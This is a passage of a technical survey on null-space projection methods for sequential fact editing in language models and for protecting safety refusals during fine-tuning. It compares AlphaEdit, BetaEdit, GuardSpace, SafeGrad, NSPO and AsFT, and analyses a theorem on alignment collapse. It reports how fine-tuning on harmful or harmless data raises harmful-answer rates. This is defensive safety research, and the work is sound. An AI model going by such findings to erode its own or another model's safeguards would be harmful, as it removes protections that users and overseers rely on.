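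The explicit solution for a single edit shows how much the sample matters. If the edit has key $k$ and asks for a change $r$ in the value, the value at any other key $x$ changes by

$$r\;\frac{k^\top P\,x}{k^\top P\,k+\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is a constant that limits the size of the update. A preserved key has $Px=0$ and keeps its value. A key outside the sample changes to the extent that its projected part overlaps with that of $k$, much as overlapping gradients caused interference in continual learning. The facts that specificity questions ask about probably have keys similar to the edited ones, so they are badly placed.

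Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced the AlphaEdit results, with 99.3% efficacy and 69.0% specificity. AlphaEdit's projection clearly helped, but the model still lost more than 20 points of specificity.

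Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, checked whether the updates stay inside the permitted subspace. After 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the part of AlphaEdit's update outside that subspace was too small to measure, while MEMIT's was 26.6% as long as its whole update. Specificity was nevertheless almost identical, at 64.43% for AlphaEdit and 64.42% for MEMIT, so satisfying the constraint evidently did little for the neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit's advantage in that test was higher efficacy, at 97.1% against MEMIT's 90.8%.

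### Why the null space is only approximate

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) show in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, which is a more basic problem. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 dimensions, and 100,000 keys that vary even slightly in every direction will span all of them. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so the exact projector would be $P=0$, which preserves everything because it permits no edits.

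AlphaEdit gets around this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, and later work uses 0.02. With a cut-off, $PK_0$ is small but not zero, and each edit disturbs the preserved values by $\Delta PK_0$. Liu and colleagues call the size of the total disturbance *knowledge leakage*:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|_F,$$

where $V_0$ holds the original values, $\Delta$ is now the sum of all updates so far, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since $P$ retains only directions with eigenvalues below 0.02,

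$$\|\Delta PK_0\|_F\le\sqrt{0.02}\;\|\Delta P\|_F\approx0.14\,\|\Delta P\|_F .$$

Like the threshold in Gradient Projection Memory, the cut-off lets in first-order interference, which smaller updates do not cure.

Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the leakage from AlphaEdit kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection. The two methods' penalties on moving the weights help explain this. With the $\lambda$ of 15,000 used for MEMIT, a unit movement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 adds a penalty of $15{,}000\times0.01=150$. AlphaEdit's only general penalty is $\lambda_2$, which is 10 in every direction it permits. AlphaEdit therefore bans movement in the directions that the preserved keys use most, but penalizes it less than MEMIT does in directions that they use a little, where the eigenvalue lies between about 0.0007 and the cut-off.

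### How small leaks add up

How fast the total grows depends on whether the individual leaks point the same way. Suppose $n$ edits each leak by an amount $e_t$ of length 1. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_t e_t\Big\|^2=n+\sum_{s\ne t}e_s^\top e_t .$$

If 2,000 leaks all point in the same direction, they add up to 2,000 times one leak. If their directions are random, the cross terms roughly cancel and the total is only about $\sqrt{2000}\approx45$ times one leak. An average cosine of just 0.01 between pairs raises the total to about 205 times one leak, and 0.1 raises it to about 634 times. Making the edits overlap less can therefore help as much as making each leak smaller.

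This helps to explain a result that Liu and colleagues found counterintuitive. A *history-aware* method adds the keys of past edits to the ones it protects. For MEMIT, the update at step $t$ becomes

$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^\top\Big(k_tk_t^\top+\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

AlphaEdit's original objective for sequential editing has a similar term. It protects earlier edits, as expected, but also the model's general abilities. In a test on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 edits, removing the term lowered efficacy from 95.6% to zero and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.8% to 10.0%.

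Liu and colleagues prove that the history term makes the total weight change smaller, provided that no two updates have a negative inner product. The term steers each update away from directions that earlier edits have already used, so the updates add up more like random leaks than aligned ones. The team also tried to shrink the total by doubling $\lambda$, using random keys in place of past ones, and deleting the small entries of each update. All three helped somewhat but reduced efficacy.

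The history term does much less when many edits share a key. Editors normally take the key at the last word of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. When Liu and colleagues took it at the last word of the prompt, often a common one such as "is", efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% for subject keys. The model edited with prompt-word keys was useless after 2,000 edits.

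### Five thousand and ten thousand edits

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty $\lambda\|\Delta PK_0\|^2$ inside the projected problem, so that the optimization again discourages leakage. It also recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits from a covariance that includes the keys of all edits so far.

They compared it with history-aware versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit on CounterFact, making one edit at a time. Their efficacy score is stricter than the usual one because it counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's most probable answer. The table gives this score as a percentage.

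| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |

After 300 edits, all three methods scored about 97% or higher on every model. By 5,000, AlphaEdit had destroyed two of the three models, while MEMIT, which uses no projection, still worked on all of them. BetaEdit was the only method that still worked on every model after 10,000 edits, but it did interfere with neighbouring facts. On Llama 3 8B, its specificity, scored in the same strict way, was 10.2% after 10,000 edits, compared with 21.8% for the unedited model. MMLU fell much less, from 60.1% after 300 edits to 57.4% after 10,000, so most of the damage to neighbouring facts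 can evidently go undetected in a general exam.

The results also depend on the benchmark. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored 93.2% on ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, while BetaEdit scored 96.6% and AlphaEdit scored zero.

On Llama 3 8B, removing either of BetaEdit's changes, the restored penalty or the refreshed projector, reduced efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits to zero. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered it by less than a point. The version without refreshing has MEMIT's penalty, the history term and a projector frozen at the start. MEMIT has only the first two and reached 87.1%, so the frozen projector itself seems to have done harm. It probably confines all the edits to the same limited set of directions, where they overlap more. Adding BetaEdit's refreshed constraint to MEMIT and two similar methods helped, and all three then kept working for 10,000 edits.

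Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit for the same numbers of edits and used the usual two-answer score. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, which is what guessing would give. For Llama 3 8B this fits the zero in the table, since a model that produces nonsense scores zero on the strict test and about half on the two-answer test. But after 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, which accumulating leaks can't explain. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artifact of the evaluation, and the table's 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits suggests that the model can still work after that many.

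Other tests on Llama 3 8B show a clearer decline. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look risky. Performance on it also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though none of the edits involved refusals.

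### Protecting earlier edits

A projector computed once from Wikipedia facts does not cover the facts that the editor has since inserted. AlphaEdit protects those only through a penalty. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, instead shrink the projector after every batch of edits. They project the new keys, find the main directions $Q$ of the result with a singular value decomposition, and set

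$$P_{\text{new}}=P-QQ^\top .$$

Suppose keys have three dimensions and all the preserved keys lie along the first axis, so $P$ permits changes only along the second and third. The first edit has key $(5,1,0)$, whose projection is $(0,1,0)$. EvoEdit then removes this direction from the permitted ones, leaving only the third axis. A second edit with key $(2,1,1)$ must therefore make its change along the third axis, where the first key is zero, so the first fact is unaffected. With the frozen projector, the second edit would write along $(0,1,1)$, and half of its change would also apply to the first key unless a penalty limited this effect. The drawback of EvoEdit here is that it has no directions left for a third edit.

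Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and tested how well it retained the first 100. Its accuracy on those 100 fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit had 98.3% efficacy and 63.9% specificity, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. EvoEdit was also faster, even though it updates the projector, because it solves a smaller system of equations for each update. It took 8.9 seconds to make 500 edits in batches of 100, while AlphaEdit took 22.0 seconds.

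Under EvoEdit's theorem, the projector excludes every key so far if the procedure discards nothing. In practice, the procedure discards small singular values, and the bound on the resulting error is a sum over all the steps, capped at 1. Two projectors cannot differ by more than 1 in the norm used, so the bound is uninformative once the sum reaches the cap. EvoEdit also starts from a projector with a cut-off, as AlphaEdit does, so its edits can still affect the original knowledge. That may be one reason specificity stayed about 25 points below the unedited model's.

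In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method for editing whole passages of text. It protects the model's original knowledge with a penalty equivalent to MEMIT's, and past edits with a projector that starts as the identity and loses directions after each edit. They measured the leak onto past edits for 500 edits, using the keys of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For each edit, they divided the update's effect on all earlier keys together by its effect on its own keys, leaving out the size of each edit's requested change. The median ratio was 9.02 without the projector and 0.305 with it.

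The ratio of 9.02 pools the update's effect on hundreds of old keys, so the effect on any one of them is smaller than the ratio suggests. The 500 edits used 1,427 keys, so an edit halfway through had about 700 before it and about three of its own. If the effect is spread evenly, the update affected a typical old key a little over half as strongly as one of its own. With the projector, it affected an old key about 2% as strongly. The effect isn't zero because the method uses the projector when solving for the update but does not project the final result. Projecting the result would remove the effect on past keys, but the penalty would then have controlled a different update from the one applied.

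Swapping the two kinds of protection worked badly. Replacing the penalty for original knowledge with AlphaEdit's approximate null space reduced the similarity between Llama 3 8B's answers and the target passages from 76.2 to 8.2 on one benchmark. Replacing the projector for past edits with a penalty reduced it to 4.0. This is probably because the two sets of keys differ so much in size. Keys in this layer of Qwen2.5-7B have 18,944 dimensions, so 1,427 past keys leave an exact null space of at least 17,517 dimensions. The 100,000 Wikipedia keys leave none, so a projector onto an approximate null space must either let edits disturb original knowledge or block useful edits.

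### When edits to one layer change the keys of the next

These methods usually edit five or six layers at once, so a leak in one layer also shifts the keys that reach the next. If layer 4 leaks, a preserved key $k$ arrives at layer 5 as $k+\delta$. After an update $\Delta$ to that layer, its output is

$$(W+\Delta)(k+\delta)=Wk+\Delta k+W\delta+\Delta\delta .$$

The term $\Delta k$ is the leak from layer 5, and $W\delta$ is the leak from layer 4 after it passes through $W$. The last term, $\Delta\delta$, multiplies the changes in the two layers, which reintroduces curvature across layers even though each layer is linear in its own weights. A projector built from the original keys does not protect against $\delta$.

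The closest measurement comes from Sugawara and Okada's experiment on merging edits. They used AlphaEdit to make 500 different edits in each of ten copies of GPT-2 XL, then combined the updates into one model. One existing merging rule multiplies each update by a matrix before adding them up. This moved the combined update partly out of the permitted subspace, much as Adam's rescaling can undo a gradient projection. The part outside had 14% of the norm of the whole update, and efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when all 5,000 edits were made in one model.

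Sugawara and Okada derived a merging rule that stays inside the subspace. It provably gives the same update as editing one model, as long as everyone computes the keys from the same model state. Editing several layers breaks this condition, because each copy's changes to lower layers alter the keys that its higher layers receive. Across the five edited layers, the difference between the merged and single-model updates averaged 45% of the single-model update's size, and it grew with each successive layer. When they edited only the last of the five layers, the difference was 1.8%.

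Some of that contrast comes from the randomly generated text templates that the editor uses to build its keys. These alone made a related measure of the keys differ by 9% to 12% between runs, whereas the single-layer test held the templates fixed. Still, the widening from layer to layer is what we would expect if lower edits shift the keys above them. The effect on behaviour was modest, with efficacy 2.4 points below that of the single model.

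These keys belong to the edited facts, but the guarantee concerns the keys of preserved facts, which the projection should disturb much less. A direct test would record the keys of preserved prompts at every edited layer before and after several thousand edits, then measure how much of each shifted key the original projector still maps to zero.

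## Keeping fine-tuning gradients away from safety behaviour

A model's refusals can weaken even when nobody trains against them, for example after thousands of unrelated fact edits or after ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists several studies in which harmless training data weakened a model's guardrails. A company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model therefore risks serving a less safe one, and the risk is much greater if some of the customers' data is harmful.

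Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, measured both effects. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model's *harmful score*, the percentage of its answers to harmful prompts that were unsafe, was 4.4% before fine-tuning, 8.8% after fine-tuning on maths alone, and 56.0% when a tenth of the examples were harmful. A separate model classifies the answers as safe or unsafe, and teams use different classifiers, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

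Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. At rank 8, a layer with 16.8 million weights has 65,536 trainable parameters. Training fewer parameters doesn't make fine-tuning safe, since the 8.8% and 56.0% above both come from LoRA.

### Projecting against a fresh safety gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use much the same rule as Gradient Episodic Memory. At every step they compute the gradient $g_u$ of the customer's task and the gradient $g_a$ of an alignment loss, using a small set of harmful prompts. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_u^\top g_a<0$, they remove the conflicting part and then add the alignment gradient:

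$$g = g_u-\frac{g_u^\top g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}\,g_a+\rho\,g_a .$$

If there is no conflict, $g_u$ stays the same. The constant $\rho$ is normally 1. Either way, a small plain gradient descent step along $-g$ lowers the alignment loss on that batch by at least $\eta\rho\|g_a\|^2$, to first order. Yi and colleagues prove no theorem about the method, and they train with AdamW, whose rescaling can reintroduce some of the conflict.

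The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the current one. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss and its gradient are zero and the projection has nothing to remove. Once the weights have moved by $\Delta$, the loss is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ and its gradient is about $F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the harmful prompts. The protected gradient therefore appears only after the model has begun to drift, and the added term $\rho g_a$ pulls the model back. This is probably a large part of why the method works. A refreshed projection alone never corrects the small errors left by finite steps, but here those errors increase the loss, so training reduces them.

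The main experiments fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Training took 1,000 steps and used 100 safety examples. Averaged over the mixtures, the harmful score was 4.0% with SafeGrad, compared with 49.4% after plain fine-tuning, and task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3%. SafeGrad's harmful score barely depended on the share of harmful data, whereas the score for SafeInstr, which only adds safety examples to the training set, rose from 3.1% at the lowest share to 37.5% at the highest. At the highest share, SafeInstr's harmful score rose throughout training, while SafeGrad's stayed flat.

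The ablation study doesn't include a run with the KL term and no projection, so it is hard to say how much the projection contributes. The nearest comparison, at 20% harmful data, is between SafeInstr, which scored 32.7%, and a version of SafeGrad that also trains on the text of the refusals, which scored 11.7%. SafeGrad also gives the safety examples more weight, so the projection may account for only some of that difference. Switching SafeGrad to the KL loss lowered its score to 4.4%. The full method needs nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning.

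Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients. It was −0.16 when all of the customer's data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter was, and 0.02 when none was. On harmless data, then, there is on average no conflict to project away. Yet the maths-only run above doubled Llama-2's harmful score. The two results come from different models, but together they suggest that damage from harmless data may come mostly from higher-order effects. Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition describes such effects, giving a set of conditions under which curvature carries training into sensitive directions. SafeGrad's pull toward the original outputs might reduce this damage, but its main tests all included harmful data.

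### How many directions does safety need?

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects a subspace rather than the single direction that one batch gives. The paper finds that safety gradients occupy only a few dimensions, that task gradients spread over many more, and that the two often conflict. Its method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. A single example is enough to estimate the subspace's main direction, so updating the estimate as the weights change would take little compute.

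They prove that training with SPF still converges on the task and that the drift in safety stays bounded. The bound still allows some drift, and its usefulness depends on how fast it grows over a run. In their experiments, SPF recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, including after adversarial fine-tuning and what they call deep fine-tuning.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports the claim that few dimensions matter. It repairs models fine-tuned on harmful data by moving their weights along the leading directions of a safety gradient. Twenty directions were enough to restore the original level of safety. But a guarantee has to cover every weight change that could weaken refusals, and there may be many more of these than a repair needs to find.

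*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) presents opposing evidence. In five Llama and Qwen models, Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces which amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour, and they conclude that subspace-based defences face fundamental limits. If they are right, protecting safety thoroughly would also block useful learning. The good task accuracies in this section don't really count against that, because the tasks are narrow, and one such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative may need only a small subspace.

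### Protecting the inputs that trigger refusals

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose, carries the null-space idea from fact editing over to refusals. They run 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model, collect the inputs $X$ that each layer receives, and build a frozen projector $P$ with $PX=0$ in the same way as AlphaEdit. During fine-tuning each layer computes

$$(W'+BAP)\,x,\qquad W'=W-B_0A_0P,$$

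where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the adapter's starting values. Subtracting their product means that the model starts out unchanged. For a protected input $Px=0$, so whatever $A$ and $B$ become, the output is $W'x=Wx$.

As with Gradient Projection Memory, this holds for weight changes of any size. It also holds under Adam because the projector is part of the layer itself, whereas SafeGrad projects the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. AdamW can rescale the updates to $A$ and $B$ in any way, and the product of the two matrices still passes through $P$.

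The method's other component is the adapter's starting values. Zhang, Yang and colleagues decompose $W$ into parts ranked by their effect on harmful prompts, and build the adapter from the 128 parts with the least effect. This helps only slightly. In the GSM8K run with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 3.6% with both components, 5.2% with the projector alone, and 52.0% with the starting values alone.

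The proof has gaps. If the 520 prompts had only ten tokens each, they would give 5,200 input vectors, more than the 4,096 input dimensions of most layers in Llama-2-7B, so the exact null space would probably contain only zero. The method's diagram marks the retained eigenvalues as *approximately* zero, so GuardSpace presumably uses a cut-off and, like AlphaEdit, still allows some change to the layer's outputs on the protected prompts.

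The protected inputs also come only from the prompts. Even with an exact projector, the guarantee covers only the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, because later predictions also take the answer's own tokens as inputs, and those are not protected. An answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, which may be why protecting the first token is enough in practice.

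The guarantee does not cover prompts outside the sample, but the method generalises to them fairly well. On 180 harmful prompts from another dataset, fine-tuning with GuardSpace moved the model's internal representations by an average distance of 1.74, compared with 9.71 for plain LoRA. An exact guarantee covering those prompts would have kept this distance at zero. The harmful score fell from 24.8% when 120 prompts were used to build the projector to 4.4% with 220, and changed little with more.

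Over four tasks, again with 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 43.1% after fine-tuning with plain LoRA and 2.7% with GuardSpace. Average task performance was 62.7% with LoRA and 64.4% with GuardSpace. The original model's harmful score was 4.4%, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute GuardSpace's lower score to the projector limiting first-order effects. That can't be the whole explanation, since perfect protection would leave the score at 4.4%. The scores mostly come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so the difference between 4.4% and 2.7% may be only about four answers.

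On other test sets, GuardSpace did slightly worse than the original model. Its harmful score on HEx-PHI, a set of prompts that violate usage policies, was 18.8%, compared with 15.2% for the original and 59.1% for plain LoRA.

They also tracked the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) on HEx-PHI over ten passes through the data, or about 1,250 steps at the batch size they used for the other methods. With the projector, the rate stayed close to its floor throughout. Without it, the rate rose above 20% after about seven passes, so a test that stopped after five would have missed most of the damage. With a random projector, the rate was near 100% from the start. Restricting the adapter arbitrarily is evidently not enough, though it is odd that a random restriction did worse than none.

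### The reverse case: protecting abilities from safety training

Safety training can damage general abilities, and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algebra to this problem in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The method, NSPO, protects the inputs that each layer receives on 1,000 prompts about common sense, maths and code. It computes the projector once, from the original model, and treats eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero.

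NSPO projects each layer's gradient rather than the weights, so its guarantee covers plain gradient descent. An optimizer like Adam could undo part of the projection, which can't happen in GuardSpace. Niu and colleagues also prove that, for some learning rate, the projected step does not worsen the safety objective. This result follows from the same argument as for OGD, and it doesn't establish how safe the model can become while it stays within the permitted directions.

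They trained on 11,000 prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate on two collections of harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 0.2% (HarmBench) and from 34.2% to 16.8% (SORRY-Bench). Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where the win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Training the same model on pairs of safer and less safe answers, with no projection, gave a similar attack success rate on SORRY-Bench (14.8%) but cut GSM8K accuracy to 62.6%.

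Building the projector from more prompts preserved abilities better but made the safety training less effective, as expected when the permitted space shrinks. Niu and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of general prompts. NSPO shifted them about as much as standard training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and less than training without the penalty. The plotting method distorts distances, but under an exact guarantee the plot would have shown no shift for the protected inputs.

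Sun and colleagues, who also protected general abilities during safety training, found that a frozen projection failed to preserve short factual answers. NSPO's seven ability tests don't measure that kind of recall, so NSPO could have the same weakness.

### Moving along the alignment direction

All of the methods so far keep the weights from moving in certain dangerous directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, appear to recommend the opposite. They take the difference $d$ between the weights of an aligned chat model and those of the base model it came from, call it the alignment direction, and penalise any movement *orthogonal* to it. With $C$ as the projection onto $d$, the training loss becomes

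$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-C)\,\Delta W\|^2 .$$

The direction stays fixed, and the penalty discourages movement away from it without forbidding it. The paper proves no guarantee, but it measures how far the weights could move before safety collapsed. In Llama-2, they could move about 13 times as far along $d$ as along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves them. The ratio was about 44 in Qwen-2 and 67 in Gemma-2.

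The two prescriptions are compatible because they start from different directions. A gradient-based defence keeps updates perpendicular to a direction identified as dangerous, while AsFT keeps them parallel to a direction that seems safe. Suppose a model has three weights, with the alignment direction along the first axis and the harmful direction along the second. The gradient-based defence uses a projection to block movement along the second axis only, while AsFT penalises movement along the second and third. Both restrict the harmful direction, but AsFT also restricts the third axis, where a good deal of harmless learning may take place.

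Yang and colleagues tested both prescriptions. When the base model isn't available, they estimate harmful directions from harmful data and keep training orthogonal to them. They tested the methods on news classification with 10% harmful data and averaged the results over training sets of 500 to 2,500 examples. The harmful score was 14.8% with plain fine-tuning, 9.0% with this alternative and 3.2% with AsFT. Task accuracy was about 84% with all three methods.

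It is less clear that the alignment direction itself deserves the credit. The cosine between $d$ and harmful updates averaged 0.0006, and between $d$ and random directions it was 0.0085. Both are tiny. If $d$ is a single direction, more than 99.99% of the squared length of either kind of movement is orthogonal to it, and useful updates are probably similar. The penalty is then almost the same as $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$, which discourages *all* movement away from the starting weights. (If the formula treats $d$ as a matrix for each layer, it spares that matrix's whole column space, and the strength of the penalty depends on the matrix's rank.)

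In an ablation, penalising movement along $d$ left the harmful score high. But if $d$ is a single direction, this penalty restricts almost nothing, so the score would stay high even if $d$ had no special connection with safety. Comparing AsFT with an ordinary distance penalty of the same strength would be more informative.

The sign of the movement along $d$ also matters, but AsFT's penalty ignores it. Moving forward may well be safe, but moving the weights by exactly $-d$ turns the aligned model back into the unaligned base model, and the penalty for that is zero. *LoX* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest components of this weight difference.

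### Long runs and repeated fine-tuning

SafeGrad refreshes its protected direction at every step, while the other three methods in the table use directions frozen at the start. The step counts assume the reported batch sizes and numbers of passes applied throughout.

| Method | What defines the constraint | When computed | What is proved | Longest training described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Alignment loss on 100 safety examples | Every step | Nothing | 1,000 steps |
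| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on 520 harmful prompts | Once | Outputs on those inputs stay the same, if the null space is exact | About 1,250 steps |
| NSPO | Layer inputs on 1,000 general prompts | Once | The same, for plain gradient steps | 11,000 prompts |
| AsFT | Difference between aligned and base weights | Once | Nothing | About 3,125 steps |

These runs are short, and the step counts for SafeGrad, GuardSpace and AsFT make those three look longer than they are, because each made ten passes over at most 2,500 examples. By the last few passes, a model has usually learned most of such a small set, so its gradients shrink and its weights move less. Ten thousand steps on fresh data would probably be a harder test.

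Freezing matters less for GuardSpace and NSPO than for AsFT, because their original projector remains valid as long as the layers' outputs on the protected inputs stay fixed, as in Gradient Projection Memory. This argument doesn't apply to AsFT, whose safe direction could change as the weights move. The evidence on how much the geometry of safety changes is mixed. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, and uses second-order information to restore safety after training. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that even harmless fine-tuning changes the geometry.

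Each run in the SafeGrad, GuardSpace, NSPO and AsFT experiments starts from the original aligned model, so none of them tests repeated fine-tuning of the same model. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites SafeAnchor, a method by Guo, Wu and Yiu that aims to stop safety from eroding as a model adapts to one domain after another.

GuardSpace could reuse its projector for any number of fine-tunes if the null space is exact, but if it is only approximate, the leaks would add up across fine-tunes, as they do over thousands of edits with AlphaEdit.

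If each new SafeGrad run took the previous run's output as its reference model, the KL loss would start again from zero and would then penalise departures from a model that earlier runs may have made less safe. Using the original aligned model as the reference in every run would avoid this.

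## A theorem that curvature carries fine-tuning into safety-sensitive directions

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals even when its gradients do not, on average, conflict with safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., February 2026) argues that this happens because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training toward the directions that matter for safety, even if training starts at right angles to them. According to the paper, safety then degrades with the fourth power of training time. The mechanism is real, and case (a) of the two-weight example is an instance of it. But the proof has a gap, and the theorem does not cover a projection applied at every step, although the paper uses it to criticise that defence.

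### Why a random update should be harmless

Their starting point is an argument that narrow fine-tuning ought to be safe. Take a model with $n$ weights whose safety depends on a sensitive subspace of $d$ dimensions, and move the weights a distance $\eta$ in a direction $r$ picked uniformly at random. A random direction favours no axis, so each axis receives on average $1/n$ of the squared length, and the sensitive subspace receives $d/n$. The average protected loss is

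$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,r^\top F r\right]=\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the protected behaviour and $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. In a model with three billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, one part in 30 million of the squared length falls in the sensitive subspace. The movement inside it is then about 0.02% as long as the whole step.

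The mathematics is right, but training doesn't move weights at random. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which altering a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while altering a random 3% did almost nothing. They treat this as evidence against the argument, but the argument predicts that random changes will be harmless.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing the updates for a new task with the high-curvature directions of the old task's loss. Nearly 10% of the updates aligned with the top 0.06% of those directions, more than 150 times what an even spread would give. Random perturbations did not align this way and caused negligible forgetting. The experiments tested continual learning, not refusals, but they contradict the premise that updates are effectively random.

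### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues replace the random update with three assumptions about the starting point $\theta_0$, which they call the *Alignment Instability Condition*. Let $g_L$ and $H_L$ be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_0$. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $F$, and let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the sensitive subspace, the span of the top $d$ eigenvectors of $F$.

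*Low-rank sensitivity* requires a few directions to account for nearly all of the sensitivity:

$$\lambda_d\ge\lambda,\qquad \sum_{j>d}\lambda_j\le\varepsilon .$$

*Initial orthogonality* requires the fine-tuning gradient to have almost no component in those directions:

$$\|\Pi g_L\|\le\varepsilon .$$

*Curvature coupling* requires the gradient to turn toward them as the weights move:

$$\|F^{1/2}\,\Pi\,H_L g_L\|\ge\gamma .$$

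The vector $H_Lg_L$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along it. The matrix $F^{1/2}$ weights a small displacement $v$ by its effect on safety, because $\|F^{1/2}v\|^2=v^\top Fv$ is twice the increase in protected loss that $v$ causes. So $\gamma$ measures how strongly the change in the gradient pushes the weights in safety-sensitive directions, with more sensitive directions counting more.

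A check for gradient conflict tests initial orthogonality and nothing else. A task can pass it and still have a large $\gamma$.

### From acceleration to a fourth power

The theorem describes *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights start with velocity $-g_L$. The gradient changes at a rate of $H_L$ times the velocity, or $-H_Lg_L$, so the velocity changes at a rate of $H_Lg_L$. The displacement is therefore $-t\,g_L+\frac{t^2}{2}H_Lg_L$, as in the two-weight example, plus a remainder of order $t^3$.

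Now keep only the part inside the sensitive subspace. Initial orthogonality makes the velocity term small there, and curvature coupling puts a floor under the acceleration term. With the constants from the appendix, the result is

$$\|F^{1/2}\Pi(\theta(t)-\theta_0)\|\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\varepsilon\,t-C't^3 ,$$

where $C'$ depends on how smooth the fine-tuning loss is.

A separate theorem converts this drift into a loss of safety. If the starting model is optimal for the protected behaviour, the protected loss $P$ is zero at $\theta_0$ and satisfies

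$$P(\theta)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|F^{1/2}\Pi(\theta-\theta_0)\|^2-C\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^3 .$$

Ignoring smaller terms, the drift is at least $\gamma t^2/2$, and half its square is at least $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16. If the gradient had started with a substantial component in the sensitive subspace, the drift would grow as $t$ and the damage as $t^2$, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by only four.

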